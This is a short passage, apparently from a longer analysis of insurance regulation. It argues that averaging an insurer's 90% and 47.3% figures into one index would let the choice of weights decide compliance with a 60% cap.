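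The regulator should also not average the two figures into a single index, because the firm could then dispute the weights. The insurer's 90% and 47.3% average 69% with equal weights, but 58% if the hours figure counts three times as much, so the choice of weights would decide whether the insurer complied with a 60% cap.
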